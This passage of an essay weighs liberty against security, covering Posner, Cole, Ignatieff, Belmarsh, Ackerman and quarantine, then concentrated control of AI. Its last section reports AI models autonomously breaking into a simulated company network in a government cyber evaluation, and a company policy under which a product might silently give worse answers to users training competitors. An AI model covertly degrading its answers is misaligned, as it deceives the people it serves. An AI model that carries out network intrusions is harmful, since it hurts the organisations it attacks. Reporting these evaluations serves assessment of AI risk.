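Posner was much less patient with the British judges who ruled against the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2004. One of them, Lord Hoffmann, wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came from "laws such as these" rather than from terrorism. In *The Religion of Civil Liberties* (2004), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Posner compared this attitude to religious dogma. He thought any sensible person could see that modern terrorism might do more harm than a law for detaining foreigners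 who could not be deported. He added that a worse attack on Britain might leave little of its civil liberties standing. This is probably his best argument, because it gives people who care mainly about liberty a reason to accept a small restriction now if it prevents an attack that would lead to much larger restrictions.

But Hoffmann also accepted some trade-offs. Posner noted that Hoffmann thought earlier terrorism in Northern Ireland had been serious enough to justify similar laws. The two judges disagreed about how dangerous al-Qaeda was. Brian Leiter, the philosopher who runs the blog, replied that in the abstract anyone should be ready to trade liberty for security. But he thought that in practice officials often have bad motives, so citizens need to restrain them in advance, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

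In *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), Posner proposed, among other things, letting computers screen every telephone call and email in the country for suspicious patterns and officials investigate what the computers found. He considered the loss of privacy small, since any abuse would probably come to light. In *The Poverty of Posner's Pragmatism*, Cole (2007) points out that Posner also wanted to make it a crime to publish leaked secrets, which would make abuse much less likely to come to light. He also doubts that the screening would help. Companies can train computers to spot stolen credit cards because thieves use them in similar ways thousands of times, but terrorist plots are too rare and too varied for that.

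Posner's rule for detention has a similar problem. He would let officials hold a suspect in secret until the rising costs of detention exceed its falling benefits, and would then require them to bring him before a judge. Cole asks how anyone could plot those costs and benefits. The benefits include the chance that a prisoner will become an informant, and the costs include the fear that secret arrests cause in his community. Posner himself calls the task "a weighing of imponderables", though he thinks officials have a duty to attempt it.

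Cole's main objection is that Posner misunderstands what a constitution is for. People who know they will be tempted to smoke tonight, and will regret it later, may commit themselves in advance. Similarly, citizens who know they will want harsh measures when they are afraid can adopt rules while they are calm. Rules that only tell officials to weigh costs and benefits do not bind them to anything. Cole thinks the commitment matters most when a frightened majority is deciding about the liberty of an unpopular minority.

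Posner had once made a similar argument. In an earlier book, which Cole quotes, he opposed letting judges authorise torture even to find a hidden bomb, because once it was allowed to save thousands of lives, officials would soon press to use it to save hundreds, then tens. Cole replies that the same would happen with milder forms of coercion, which Posner was willing to judge by balancing.

Cole accepts that "at some level of generality, a balance must be struck", so he and Posner disagree mainly about when to strike it. A rule made in advance protects people from decisions made in fear, but the people who write it may not foresee every danger. Posner argued that terrorists with weapons of mass destruction were such a danger. Cole replied that earlier generations had kept their principles after the invention of the nuclear bomb. His argument is strongest for measures like secret detention,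 where the burden falls on a few people and nobody can measure the benefit. It is less convincing when the danger is well documented and everyone would share the burden.

### Ignatieff's lesser evils

In *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*, the opening chapter of his 2004 book *The Lesser Evil*, Michael Ignatieff looks for a position between Posner's and that of the strict civil libertarians. He argues that neither rights nor necessity should automatically prevail in an emergency. A government may sometimes have to violate a person's dignity to save many lives, but the violation is still wrong. His example is a relentless interrogation that uses no physical force but pushes a suspect to the limit of his endurance.

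Ignatieff argues that an act should be called wrong even when it is permitted, because officials who remember that they are doing wrong will do less of it. They will apply the measure to as few people as possible, use it only as a last resort, and defend it before legislators, judges and journalists who can challenge them, a process he calls adversarial justification. The American detentions after September 2001 failed these standards, because it is always wrong to round up people on the basis of ethnicity or religion instead of evidence about each person.

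A second chapter, *The Ethics of Emergency*, explains how Ignatieff differs from Richard Posner. During the Second World War the United States interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. Posner defended the decision, arguing that officials could not have known it was useless and were right to err on the side of caution. Ignatieff objects that Posner passed over the irreparable harm to the people interned. Both men are willing to balance liberty against security, but Ignatieff thinks a simple calculation is biased towards security because the majority always outnumbers the minority. He also insists that a restriction is justified only if it improves security, and that suspects should keep the right to a lawyer and a judge.

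His limits may weaken when people need them most. After another attack as large as that of September 2001, he writes, "most bets—and gloves—would be off", though officials would still have to justify themselves in public. He also expects open debate to correct mistakes, and cites Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose public hearings on alleged Communists ruined innocent people and eventually McCarthy himself. That correction took four years and depended on people being able to watch, which they cannot do when a prisoner is held in a secret jail.

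### Whether governments are near the frontier

All these defences assume that a restriction makes people somewhat safer. In 2001, however, there was clearly some room to improve security without restricting liberty. In *Protecting Privacy and Liberty*, published in *Nature* six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Schneier (2001) argued that the best ways to improve security do not reduce liberty at all. Leiter thought that proper airport security, of the kind Britain, France and Israel already had, would have prevented the attacks.

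That leaves open whether governments used up the slack later. One of the best-documented tests is the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. The agency gathered nearly all the call records of certain large telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst who suspected a number could look up every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would bring up more than 420,000 numbers.

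The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to secret files, reported on the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the government should end the programme.

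The two dissenters argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a measure of success. They said the records could also help officials rule out an American link to a foreign plot and might prove valuable in a future crisis. This is a reasonable point, since insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. But the majority had considered such benefits and found them limited, partly because investigators could get the records they needed through narrower requests. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

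If the majority was right, the programme was well below the frontier and involved no trade, because the government could have restored people's privacy with almost no loss of safety. The history also counts against deference. A secret court had been approving the programme since 2006, but the public learned of it only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. Outsiders were able to judge the programme's value once they saw the files, but they had months to do so, far longer than a judge who must rule in the week after an attack.

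In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the September 11 attacks. They assumed that earlier measures already prevented half of the expected losses, and that the new spending prevented another 45 per cent. If a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would cause $100 million in losses, the new spending saves $45 million for each such attack that would otherwise occur. The $75 billion would be justified only if 1,667 of these attacks would otherwise occur each year, or more than four a day.

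The result depends heavily on the size of the attack, as the same calculation shows for larger losses.

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 5 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

The third row is close to broad estimates of the cost of the September 2001 attacks, and the last row could represent a nuclear explosion in a large city. Someone who thinks terrorists would otherwise destroy a city every thirty years can therefore defend the total spending. But they should then want the government to spend most of the money on stopping nuclear attacks, and much of it went to other things.

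Individual measures also differed enormously in value. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. Wasting money is not the same as wasting liberty, but gaps this large are hard to explain unless the government makes systematic errors. The doors were well worth the money, and some searches and wiretaps surely prevent attacks, but nobody should assume that a given restriction improved safety without evidence that it did.

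### Measures taken for show

Some useless security measures are symbolic, and Waldron warns against these, especially when they take liberties from a minority. He also points out that a greater danger does not make a proposed restriction more effective, so it is no reason to adopt one that doesn't work.

Cass Sunstein attributes voters' support for such measures to what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and $10 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was losing $20, the typical answers at the same odds were $1 and $18. In another study he cites, people offered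 more for flight insurance that covered only death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism.

Such people will support an expensive measure against a terrifying attack almost regardless of how likely the attack is. Politicians who depend on their votes have little reason to correct them. In *The Weakness of the Strong*, another chapter of his book, Ignatieff agrees that liberal democracies have often exaggerated the threat from terrorism. Vermeule could answer that people are just as likely to neglect probability when they imagine a police state. That would be a good reason for both sides to use numbers, but it would not support the assumption that government policy is already close to the best available.

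Measures taken for show have one serious defence, which is that they can reduce fear. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because they drove instead of flying. If soldiers standing in airports had persuaded those people to fly, they would have saved many lives without stopping a single terrorist. Because fear does real harm, a government can reasonably inconvenience everyone a little to reduce it. But reassuring the public is a poor reason to jail someone, because there are many ways to do it without taking away that person's freedom.

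### Objections to the distributive critique

Even if many security measures fail, some work, and these best test the claim that it is unfair to burden some people for the sake of others. Defenders of trade-offs can argue that doing nothing also leaves victims. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, quotes the philosopher Martin Hollis, who says that a martyr bears the consequences of his principles himself, while a statesman's refusal to compromise "is paid for by his people". If a minister releases a dangerous man out of respect for the man's rights, it is other people, such as train passengers, who face the risk of an attack.

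The victims of a bomb count, but officials can usually choose a milder measure over a harsh one. The FBI could have questioned the men it detained in 2001, watched those it still suspected, and let the others go home. The relevant victims are the people who would have died under this milder policy but not under detention, and there may have been none. The risks are also spread differently. Officials choose whom to detain, whereas everyone on the trains shares the remaining danger of an attack because nobody knows beforehand which passengers will die.

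Some people reply that victims have a right to security, which the state violates if it fails to protect them. *Liberty or Security?*, a post by the philosopher Bas van der Vossen on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, observes that security comes in degrees. Anyone who appeals to such a right must therefore say how much security it guarantees and why people are entitled to more than they already have.

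A harder objection is that large enough numbers must matter. If jailing one innocent man for a day would certainly save a million lives, almost everyone would jail him. Mendus makes a similar argument against Waldron's absolute opposition to torture. She agrees that the silence of many scholars after 2001 was disgraceful, but she notes that most of Waldron's reasons are practical. People who consider torture are usually frightened or angry, and some enjoy cruelty, so nobody should trust their judgment. She argues that these are good reasons for a very strict rule, but they do not show that breaking it would always be wrong. For that, she thinks, Waldron relies on his Christian belief that some things are sacred, which many of his readers do not share.

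Mendus also thinks absolutism is a bad quality in a politician. She uses an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. A newly elected leader who has always condemned torture learns that bombs will explode in apartment buildings within a day, and a captured rebel probably knows where they are. If the leader refuses to have the rebel tortured, the leader's conscience stays clean, but the residents may die. Mendus argues that public office changes a person's duties. A mother may save her own children first from a burning school, but not if she is the fire officer in charge.

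Her criticism of Waldron's reasons seems right, though the practical difference is small. A frightened leader who is allowed to break the rule in a truly exceptional case will probably think his own case is exceptional. Her point that voters may want the leader to order torture carries less weight, since the voters will not be the ones tortured.

More importantly, she is writing about torture, and Waldron does not extend his absolute ban to every trade-off, so her objection does not defeat the distributive critique. One can hold that a million lives would justify jailing an innocent man and that ten would not, even if the threshold between them is vague, because cases far below it are still clearly ruled out.

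The large numbers in these arguments also usually come with small probabilities, which are easy to forget. A measure with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a million people saves ten on average. When Richard Posner warned that terrorism could kill millions "in time", he did not estimate how likely this was or how much detention would reduce the risk.

Finally, every law burdens some people for the benefit of others. Posner and Vermeule observe that legislators, officials and judges trade liberties against other goods every day. Health officials may quarantine a traveller who has caught a dangerous disease through no fault of her own, and few people would reject public health measures for that reason. If such burdens are acceptable, it is not obvious why security measures should need special justification.

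The comparison with quarantine shows how much depends on the details. A quarantined traveller is probably infectious, a test can confirm it, and she goes home when she recovers. Most people would object if officials quarantined everyone of her nationality, without tests and for as long as they liked. The critique's standard is only that there be a good reason to impose a particular loss on a particular person. Ordinary laws often meet that standard, and so do some security measures.

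An essay in The New York Review of Books grants that few people deny the need for some trade-off, but calls the reasoning "treacherous" because it starts with easy cases, such as removing shoes at the airport. Accepting this, or seat belts, does not mean accepting much harsher measures.

### Neocleous's objection to both sides

In *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* (2007), the political theorist Mark Neocleous argues that liberalism's central value has always been security. He rejects as a myth the assumption, shared by defenders and critics of trade-offs, that liberal societies care deeply about liberty and have to decide how much of it to give up. Because liberalism puts security first, he argues, liberals who start by defending liberty have no firm basis for resisting demands for more security, and some end up making thoroughly authoritarian concessions. He wants people to question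 the concept of security itself, rather than look for a better balance or a more radical idea of security.

Some classic texts support Neocleous. Locke warned that an absolute ruler could devour his subjects like a lion, but he also gave rulers a prerogative to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. Bentham regarded liberty as a branch of security. On Neocleous's view, it is no surprise that Ignatieff starts from individual dignity and ends by allowing relentless interrogation.

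But his history does not show that liberals are helpless. Liberals who value liberty as security against other people's power can object to a new police power on grounds of security, as Locke objected to absolute monarchy. Waldron and Cole make a similar argument when they point to people whom the state has made less safe. People who reject the concept of security must also still make the decisions that others use it to make, such as whether a guard may open a stranger's bag and what to do if there is a bomb in it.

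## What would make a trade-off fair

Waldron, Cole and Dworkin all accept some restrictions. None of their objections applies to a guard who opens every bag at a station because one of them may hold a bomb. Together, their arguments yield five tests:

1. **Burden.** Either everyone bears the restriction alike, or officials can justify it to the people who do bear it. A gain to others is not enough of a reason.
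2. **Effectiveness.** The measure demonstrably makes people safer. Otherwise some people lose their liberty for nothing.
3. **Least restriction.** Nothing milder would do.
4. **Compensation.** The government pays people it has burdened wrongly, since nobody else's safety makes up for what they lost.
5. **Expiry.** Someone outside the government checks the new power, and it lapses unless the legislature renews it.

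A measure that fails badly on one test can't make up for it on another. Paying someone generously for a year in jail does not make the jailing fair if jailing them made nobody safer. But the tests interact. In the week after an attack, officials cannot demonstrate much, and making them wait for proof would leave people unprotected. They can reasonably act on weak evidence if the power they use expires soon and they need better evidence to renew it.

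### Advertisements on trucks

The best-known legal argument for spreading burdens comes from *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a traffic rule. A delivery company with about 1,900 trucks in New York City challenged a fine for selling advertising space on them. The city let businesses use their trucks to advertise their own goods but not other people's goods. The company argued that a cigarette poster is just as distracting on a cigarette dealer's truck as on a delivery company's.

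The Court upheld the rule. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately about how judges should control officials. He argued that striking down a rule on due process grounds may leave every government unable to regulate the conduct at all, while an equal protection ruling lets the government keep regulating if it covers more people. Jackson thought equal protection was the better safeguard, because officials who can pick out a few people "escape the political retribution" they would face for burdening many. A ban on all truck advertising would have hit the city's big newspapers, which used it heavily, and the city would have needed a much clearer justification.

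Jackson's rule requires Americans to bear what they impose on foreigners, while Cole's test requires only that they would be willing to.

Jackson still voted against the company. He allowed the government to treat people differently if the difference was "fairly related to the object of regulation", and he thought a city could be stricter with people who advertise for hire, even though their posters were no more dangerous. His principle therefore protects a minority only if judges are strict about which differences they accept.

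### The men in Belmarsh prison

Lord Bingham, the senior judge in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), quoted Jackson's argument when the House of Lords ruled on the detention of foreign terrorism suspects. Lawyers call the ruling the Belmarsh case, after the London prison that held most of the men.

The nine men who brought the case were all foreign, and none faced a criminal charge or had any prospect of a trial. British law let the home secretary detain a foreigner while arranging to deport him, but only for as long as that reasonably took. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that a state may not send anyone to a country where he faces a real risk of torture, however dangerous he is. The government therefore could neither deport some foreign suspects nor hold them for long. In December 2001 Parliament let the home secretary detain such people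 indefinitely if he reasonably suspected them of terrorism and believed that their presence threatened national security. This conflicted with the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the government suspended that right for them. The Convention allows this in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only so far as is "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation".

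Most of the judges accepted, some reluctantly, that there was such an emergency. Bingham then asked whether the detentions were rationally connected to the aim of stopping al-Qaeda, and whether they restricted liberty more than necessary. He put the burden of proof on the government, which failed on both points.

The detention power did not apply to British suspects. Yet intelligence estimates suggested that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan over five years, and according to evidence given to an official review, nearly half of the suspects were British. The detainees were also free to leave for any country that would take them, and one went to Morocco and another to France. Bingham could not see why a man considered too dangerous to be free in London would stop being dangerous in France.

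Bail with strict conditions was a milder alternative to detention. In 2004 one detainee, known as G, got bail on condition that he stay at home, wear an electronic tag and telephone a security company five times a day. He could not have a computer or mobile phone, and could see only approved visitors. Bingham thought that conditions like these, strictly enforced, would effectively prevent terrorist activity.

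The detentions were also discriminatory, and the government had not suspended the Convention's ban on discrimination. Its lawyer compared the men with foreign suspects whom it could deport, while the men compared themselves with British suspects, whom it could not deport either. Bingham thought the men's comparison was right, because the detentions were meant to prevent terrorism and a suspect's nationality did not change the threat he posed. The Court of Appeal had found it surprising that a ban on discrimination might stop a minister from detaining a smaller group instead of a larger one. Bingham replied that the government had to justify the difference in treatment as well as the detention.

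Earlier that year ministers had said they did not want to detain British citizens in the same way because "such draconian powers would be difficult to justify". Lord Nicholls, another of the judges, answered that the power was no less draconian for a foreigner who could not safely leave. Ministers came close to admitting what Jackson feared, since they were using on foreigners a measure they thought too harsh for citizens.

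Lord Walker, the only judge to side with the government, thought the difference between citizens and foreigners was fundamental. A citizen has a right to live in Britain whatever he has done, and detaining him would be internment. A foreign detainee could go free at any time by leaving the country, so he was in "a prison with three walls". Walker added that an independent tribunal reviewed each case, and that most of the 2001 Act applied to citizens too. But most of the men stayed in prison because they feared ill-treatment abroad, so the freedom to leave was little use to them. Although Walker's distinction explains why a government may deport foreigners and not citizens, it doesn't explain why it may jail a foreigner whom it cannot deport.

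### Whether a wider burden is a fairer one

The judges could not strike down an Act of Parliament, so they declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. In March 2005 Parliament replaced it with control orders, such as curfews, that could apply to citizens too.

Jackson's mechanism worked in one respect. When ministers needed a power that could apply to citizens too, they settled for one much milder than prison, and foreign suspects benefited. But British suspects faced new restrictions and could not complain of unequal treatment. Lord Hoffmann had anticipated this, and declined to rule on discrimination because he did not want to suggest that the government could put matters right by locking up citizens as well.

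Hoffmann was right that equality is not enough. If a government holds ten innocent foreigners and then adds ten innocent citizens, it wrongs twice as many people and makes nobody better off. A government that tortured suspects of every nationality would also treat them equally. Spreading a burden does have two advantages. Voters look harder at a measure they may have to bear themselves, and no group has to accept that its liberty counts for less than other people's. Neither advantage shows that a measure is justified, since frightened voters may accept a bad measure even when it applies to everyone, including them.

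The first advantage also depends on how many people feel the burden. Although the law was general, ministers imposed control orders on only 52 people, all men suspected of Islamist terrorism. A typical voter had no more reason to expect a control order than to expect detention in Belmarsh.

A measure aimed at a few suspects can therefore pass the test of burden only if officials can justify it to each of them. A suspect need not agree, but the reason must concern evidence about him, and officials must be ready to apply it to anyone else with the same evidence against them. He must also know what the evidence is. Control orders often rested on secret material, but in 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to instruct his lawyers.

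### Ackerman's emergency constitution

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) focuses on how emergency powers end and what the government owes the people it wrongs. Ackerman argues that a democratic government that does nothing after a terrorist attack will lose public support, so politicians will ignore anyone who insists on every right at all times. He would let officials briefly detain people on suspicion, under a law designed to end the emergency. Only an actual attack could start the emergency, because security services can always report that an attack is likely.

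Renewing the emergency would become harder each time.

| Period | Support needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week or two | None; the executive acts alone |
| Next two months | A simple majority |
| Two months after that | 60 per cent |
| Two months after that | 70 per cent |
| Every further two months | 80 per cent |

The 60 per cent step comes from South Africa's constitution, according to The New York Review of Books. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact figures.

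After about six months, 88 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives could end an emergency. In the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, that many might well have been willing to do so. Ackerman cites an ACLU scorecard in which 115 members voted the organisation's way on 80 per cent of the issues it tracked. They could vote for the emergency at first, when their opposition would change nothing, and vote against it later. A small minority might also end an emergency that was still necessary, but Ackerman expects support to continue if terrorists keep striking.

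He also hopes that requiring large majorities will protect whichever minority the public blames for an attack, because its representatives may hold the deciding votes. But he concedes that this would not have helped Arab Americans much at the time, and expects it to work better in Europe, where Muslim minorities are larger.

Ackerman wants the government to pay every innocent person it detains. He points out that the American Constitution guarantees a landowner the market value of land taken for a highway, but guarantees nothing to an innocent person who has spent years in prison. When he wrote, the federal government paid at most $5,000 for a wrongful conviction, however long the sentence, and 35 states paid nothing. Families of people killed on 11 September received as much as $7.6 million. Japanese Americans interned in the Second World War waited until 1988 for $20,000 each. Ackerman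 calculates that, allowing for interest, this came to $3.36 for each day of a two-year internment.

The money would come from the security services' own budgets, which would give them a reason to release innocent people quickly. After September 2001, the FBI took an average of three months to clear a man, which at $500 a day would have cost it about $45,000 for each innocent detainee. An agency might expect Congress to reimburse it, as Ackerman admits, but it could not be sure of getting everything back.

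Cole replies in *The Priority of Morality* that the rising majorities might end emergencies on time, but that the harder question is which powers a government should have while they last. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge complain in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that Ackerman sometimes seems to limit his scheme to detention and sometimes seems to allow an open-ended list of measures. Ackerman does rule out torture and censorship. But under his scheme, a detainee could not challenge the evidence against him at his first hearing, and officials could hold him for up to sixty days before the ordinary standards of criminal law applied.

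Cole's objection is serious. Under Ackerman's rules, agents could again arrest men at a convenience store because of an anonymous call, and this time the law would clearly allow it. The men would be released sooner and with some compensation, but nobody would have given them a good reason for singling them out. Ackerman's case that such arrests work is also weak. He accepts that the security services will almost certainly know little after an attack, and hopes that arresting many people will catch a few conspirators. His best reply is that politicians will order mass arrests anyway, and that a limited power is better than an unlimited one. His plan does well on compensation and expiry, but much less well on burden and effectiveness.

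### Quarantine in an epidemic

Ackerman thinks quarantine raises fewer problems than detention, because people in quarantine are simply unlucky and officials have little reason to treat them as enemies. Even so, lawyers who drafted a model law on health emergencies for the American states in 2001 had to revise it within months, after critics objected that it relied too much on coercion.

Suppose that 1,000 people have been near patients with a deadly disease that can spread before symptoms appear. Health officials order them all to stay at home for 14 days. Only 20 are infected, but each would have infected three others, one in ten of whom would have died. The quarantine saves six lives. It also confines 980 harmless people for 14 days each, or about 38 years altogether, which is more than six years for each life saved. In the earlier example in which 50 of 500 prisoners were dangerous, harmless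 people spent only 4.5 years in jail for each life saved. If a day at home were as bad as a day in jail, the quarantine would be the worse trade-off.

Most people would still find the quarantine fairer, and the test of burden helps explain why. No one loses more than two weeks. Officials choose people based on contact with a patient, which officials can check and which could happen to almost anyone. Each person in quarantine is also safer because others must obey the same rule. This justification fails if officials enforce the rule selectively. In 1900, San Francisco sealed off about a dozen blocks of Chinatown because of plague but enforced the quarantine only against Chinese residents, and a federal court struck the quarantine down.

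Whether quarantine works depends on the disease. If people can spread an infection only after they fall ill, officials gain little by confining those who feel well. People with Ebola are generally not infectious before they have symptoms, yet in 2014 New Jersey isolated Kaci Hickox, a nurse returning from West Africa, even though she had tested negative for the virus.

The test of least restriction is harder to apply. Suppose officials could let everyone go to work and test them daily, which would catch 15 of the 20 infected people before they infected anyone. This would save 4.5 lives on average instead of the six saved by quarantine. Officials must accept a little more danger when it spares people a great loss of liberty, though there is no formula for how much. If a milder measure had to save as many lives as a harsher one, prison would nearly always be necessary, because it is harder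 to escape from than a curfew. Seven people under control orders absconded, according to a note in *Terrorizing Criminal Law*. Officials can at least avoid restrictions that save no additional lives. If a test on the fifth day reliably identifies everyone who is infected, they can send the other 980 people home then and still save all six lives, with little more than a third of the loss of liberty.

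The 980 people who turned out to be harmless still have a claim to payment, even though officials made no mistake in confining them. They gave up their time for other people's safety, and while an office worker may lose very little, a cleaner on hourly wages may be unable to pay her rent. Five days' pay for all 1,000 people, at $150 a day, would cost $750,000, or $125,000 for each life saved, compared with about $800,000 for reinforced cockpit doors. Payment also makes the quarantine work better, because people who can't afford to stay at home have a reason to hide that they were exposed.

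Expiry is the easiest test for quarantine to meet, because each order ends when the person tests negative. A second doctor or a judge can check whether the person was exposed. The secrecy that worries Sagar is hardly a problem, since officials can publish their evidence without helping an adversary. But the legal power to confine people should lapse too, or a later government might use it to break up a protest.

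All this assumes that people recover. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without ever falling ill. The city isolated her on an island in 1907 and released her three years later, when she promised to stop cooking. In 1915 officials found her cooking in a maternity hospital, where 25 people had caught the disease, and they confined her until she died in 1938. They left hundreds of other known carriers free. The city could say that it had tried a milder measure and that she had broken her promise. But she had gone to work as a laundress, which paid less than cooking, and she might have kept her promise if the city had made up the difference.

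## Who would lose and who would gain if control of AI were concentrated

Like a quarantine, several proposals about artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict people because of harm they might cause, in this case by building an AI system or using one that somebody else built. Most of these proposals would lead to concentrated control of AI, in which one or a few governments or companies decide who may build, study or use the most capable systems. Supporters hope to prevent large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and disasters in which people lose control of an AI system.

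The table sets out four kinds of proposal, assuming each works as its supporters hope. One concerns open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the learned parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

| Proposal | Who loses freedom | Who becomes safer | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single state-led project | Private companies, and scientists outside the project | Everyone | The government that runs the project |
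| Companies limit their strongest models to chosen users | Everyone the companies do not choose | The chosen users first, then people who rely on their software | The companies |
| Limits on open-weight models and computing power | Mainly people and countries that cannot train their own models | Likely victims of misuse | Governments that control the chips, and companies that sell access |
| A ban that binds everyone | Anyone who could have built or used the banned systems | Everyone | The agency that enforces the ban |

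### What the strongest models can do

Cyberattacks are the easiest of these dangers to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weak spot for models to find in its earlier test networks, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models from the American company OpenAI broke in without human help on every run they completed. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded twelve times out of twelve. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that this model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had been the first model to complete an easier test against a weakly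 defended network. AISI found that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

The December results support OpenAI's judgement that both its models have reached the level it calls "Critical". OpenAI applies this label to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

The test left out some protections that real networks have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching for intruders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit how much the public versions will help with hacking. The paper still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because one test cannot show the most a model can do. The low cost is worrying in itself. At $168 a run, an attacker with $100,000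 could make nearly 600 attempts and get into about thirty networks even if nineteen out of twenty attempts failed.

Criminals already use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-driven attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap. But the agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. Organisations can repair known weaknesses without taking liberty from anyone, just as airlines reinforced cockpit doors. Any case for restricting AI therefore has to rest on the danger that remains after those repairs.

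### One project run by the state

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the United States to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could make such a project safer, without recommending one.

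The government might not have to nationalise any company to concentrate control of AI. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence, and the government could perhaps use it to take so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Hastings-Woodhouse notes that whether this would work is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, companies would lose the freedom to build such models, and scientists outside the project would lose the chance to study them.

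Everyone might be safer in return. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may need state help to stop foreign governments from stealing their models. A single project could also pause when a model looked dangerous, whereas a company that pauses may lose its lead to a competitor. But the commission wanted the United States to race, and a government racing other countries has the same reason not to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race. Otherwise, the project could make everyone less safe, including the people who gave up their freedom for it.

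Most of the safety features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes are checks inside the project. Technical staff could call an emergency halt, and dissenting employees could speak anonymously through a representative. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or block the training of new models. These are sensible ways to help the project prevent disasters, but they do little for the people it excludes, who would have no representative on the board. Foreigners would be in the weakest position. She wants the project to plan how to use its lead without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty, but concedes that this "may prove impossible".

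### Companies that choose their users

Companies already restrict who may use some of their models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, but with tighter safeguards on hacking. According to Thesis9's account of OpenAI's documentation for the model, the company reserves a more permissive version for approved security users in a programme called Daybreak.

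Letting defenders go first makes sense, and people without access benefit too. Once Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But people gain much less if they depend on software that no approved organisation maintains. A hospital with a twenty-year-old booking system might fix its flaws with a strong model. If the hospital can't get access to one, an attacker may find the flaws first.

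The companies also gain power, even if they choose their users well. In his 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work with the best models and which research they may pursue. He describes an Anthropic policy under which one of its products might silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. The policy itself troubles Konwinski less than the fact that the company's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The case supports his concern, because a rule against training competitors protects a company's business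 at least as clearly as it protects the public.

A company that declines to sell something does not usually take away anyone's civil liberties. A locksmith, for example, may refuse to sell lock picks to strangers. But Konwinski compares AI to railways and electricity, on which whole economies came to depend, and the comparison becomes stronger as more people need AI and fewer companies supply it. When farmers could get their grain to market by only one railway, its owner could ruin a farmer by turning him away. Governments therefore required railways to serve the public on reasonable terms, though nobody thought they had to carry dynamite for every customer who asked.

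Konwinski also argues that restricting access makes AI less safe because fewer researchers can look for mistakes. He writes that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. But neither field lets everyone take part, since pilots need licences and drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine. Both fields do share information widely, such as the causes of air crashes. The comparison therefore supports public knowledge about frontier models more strongly than public access to them.

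His remedy is a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier without joining a private company. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and he admits the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He does not say whether the commons would publish models that could help an attacker.

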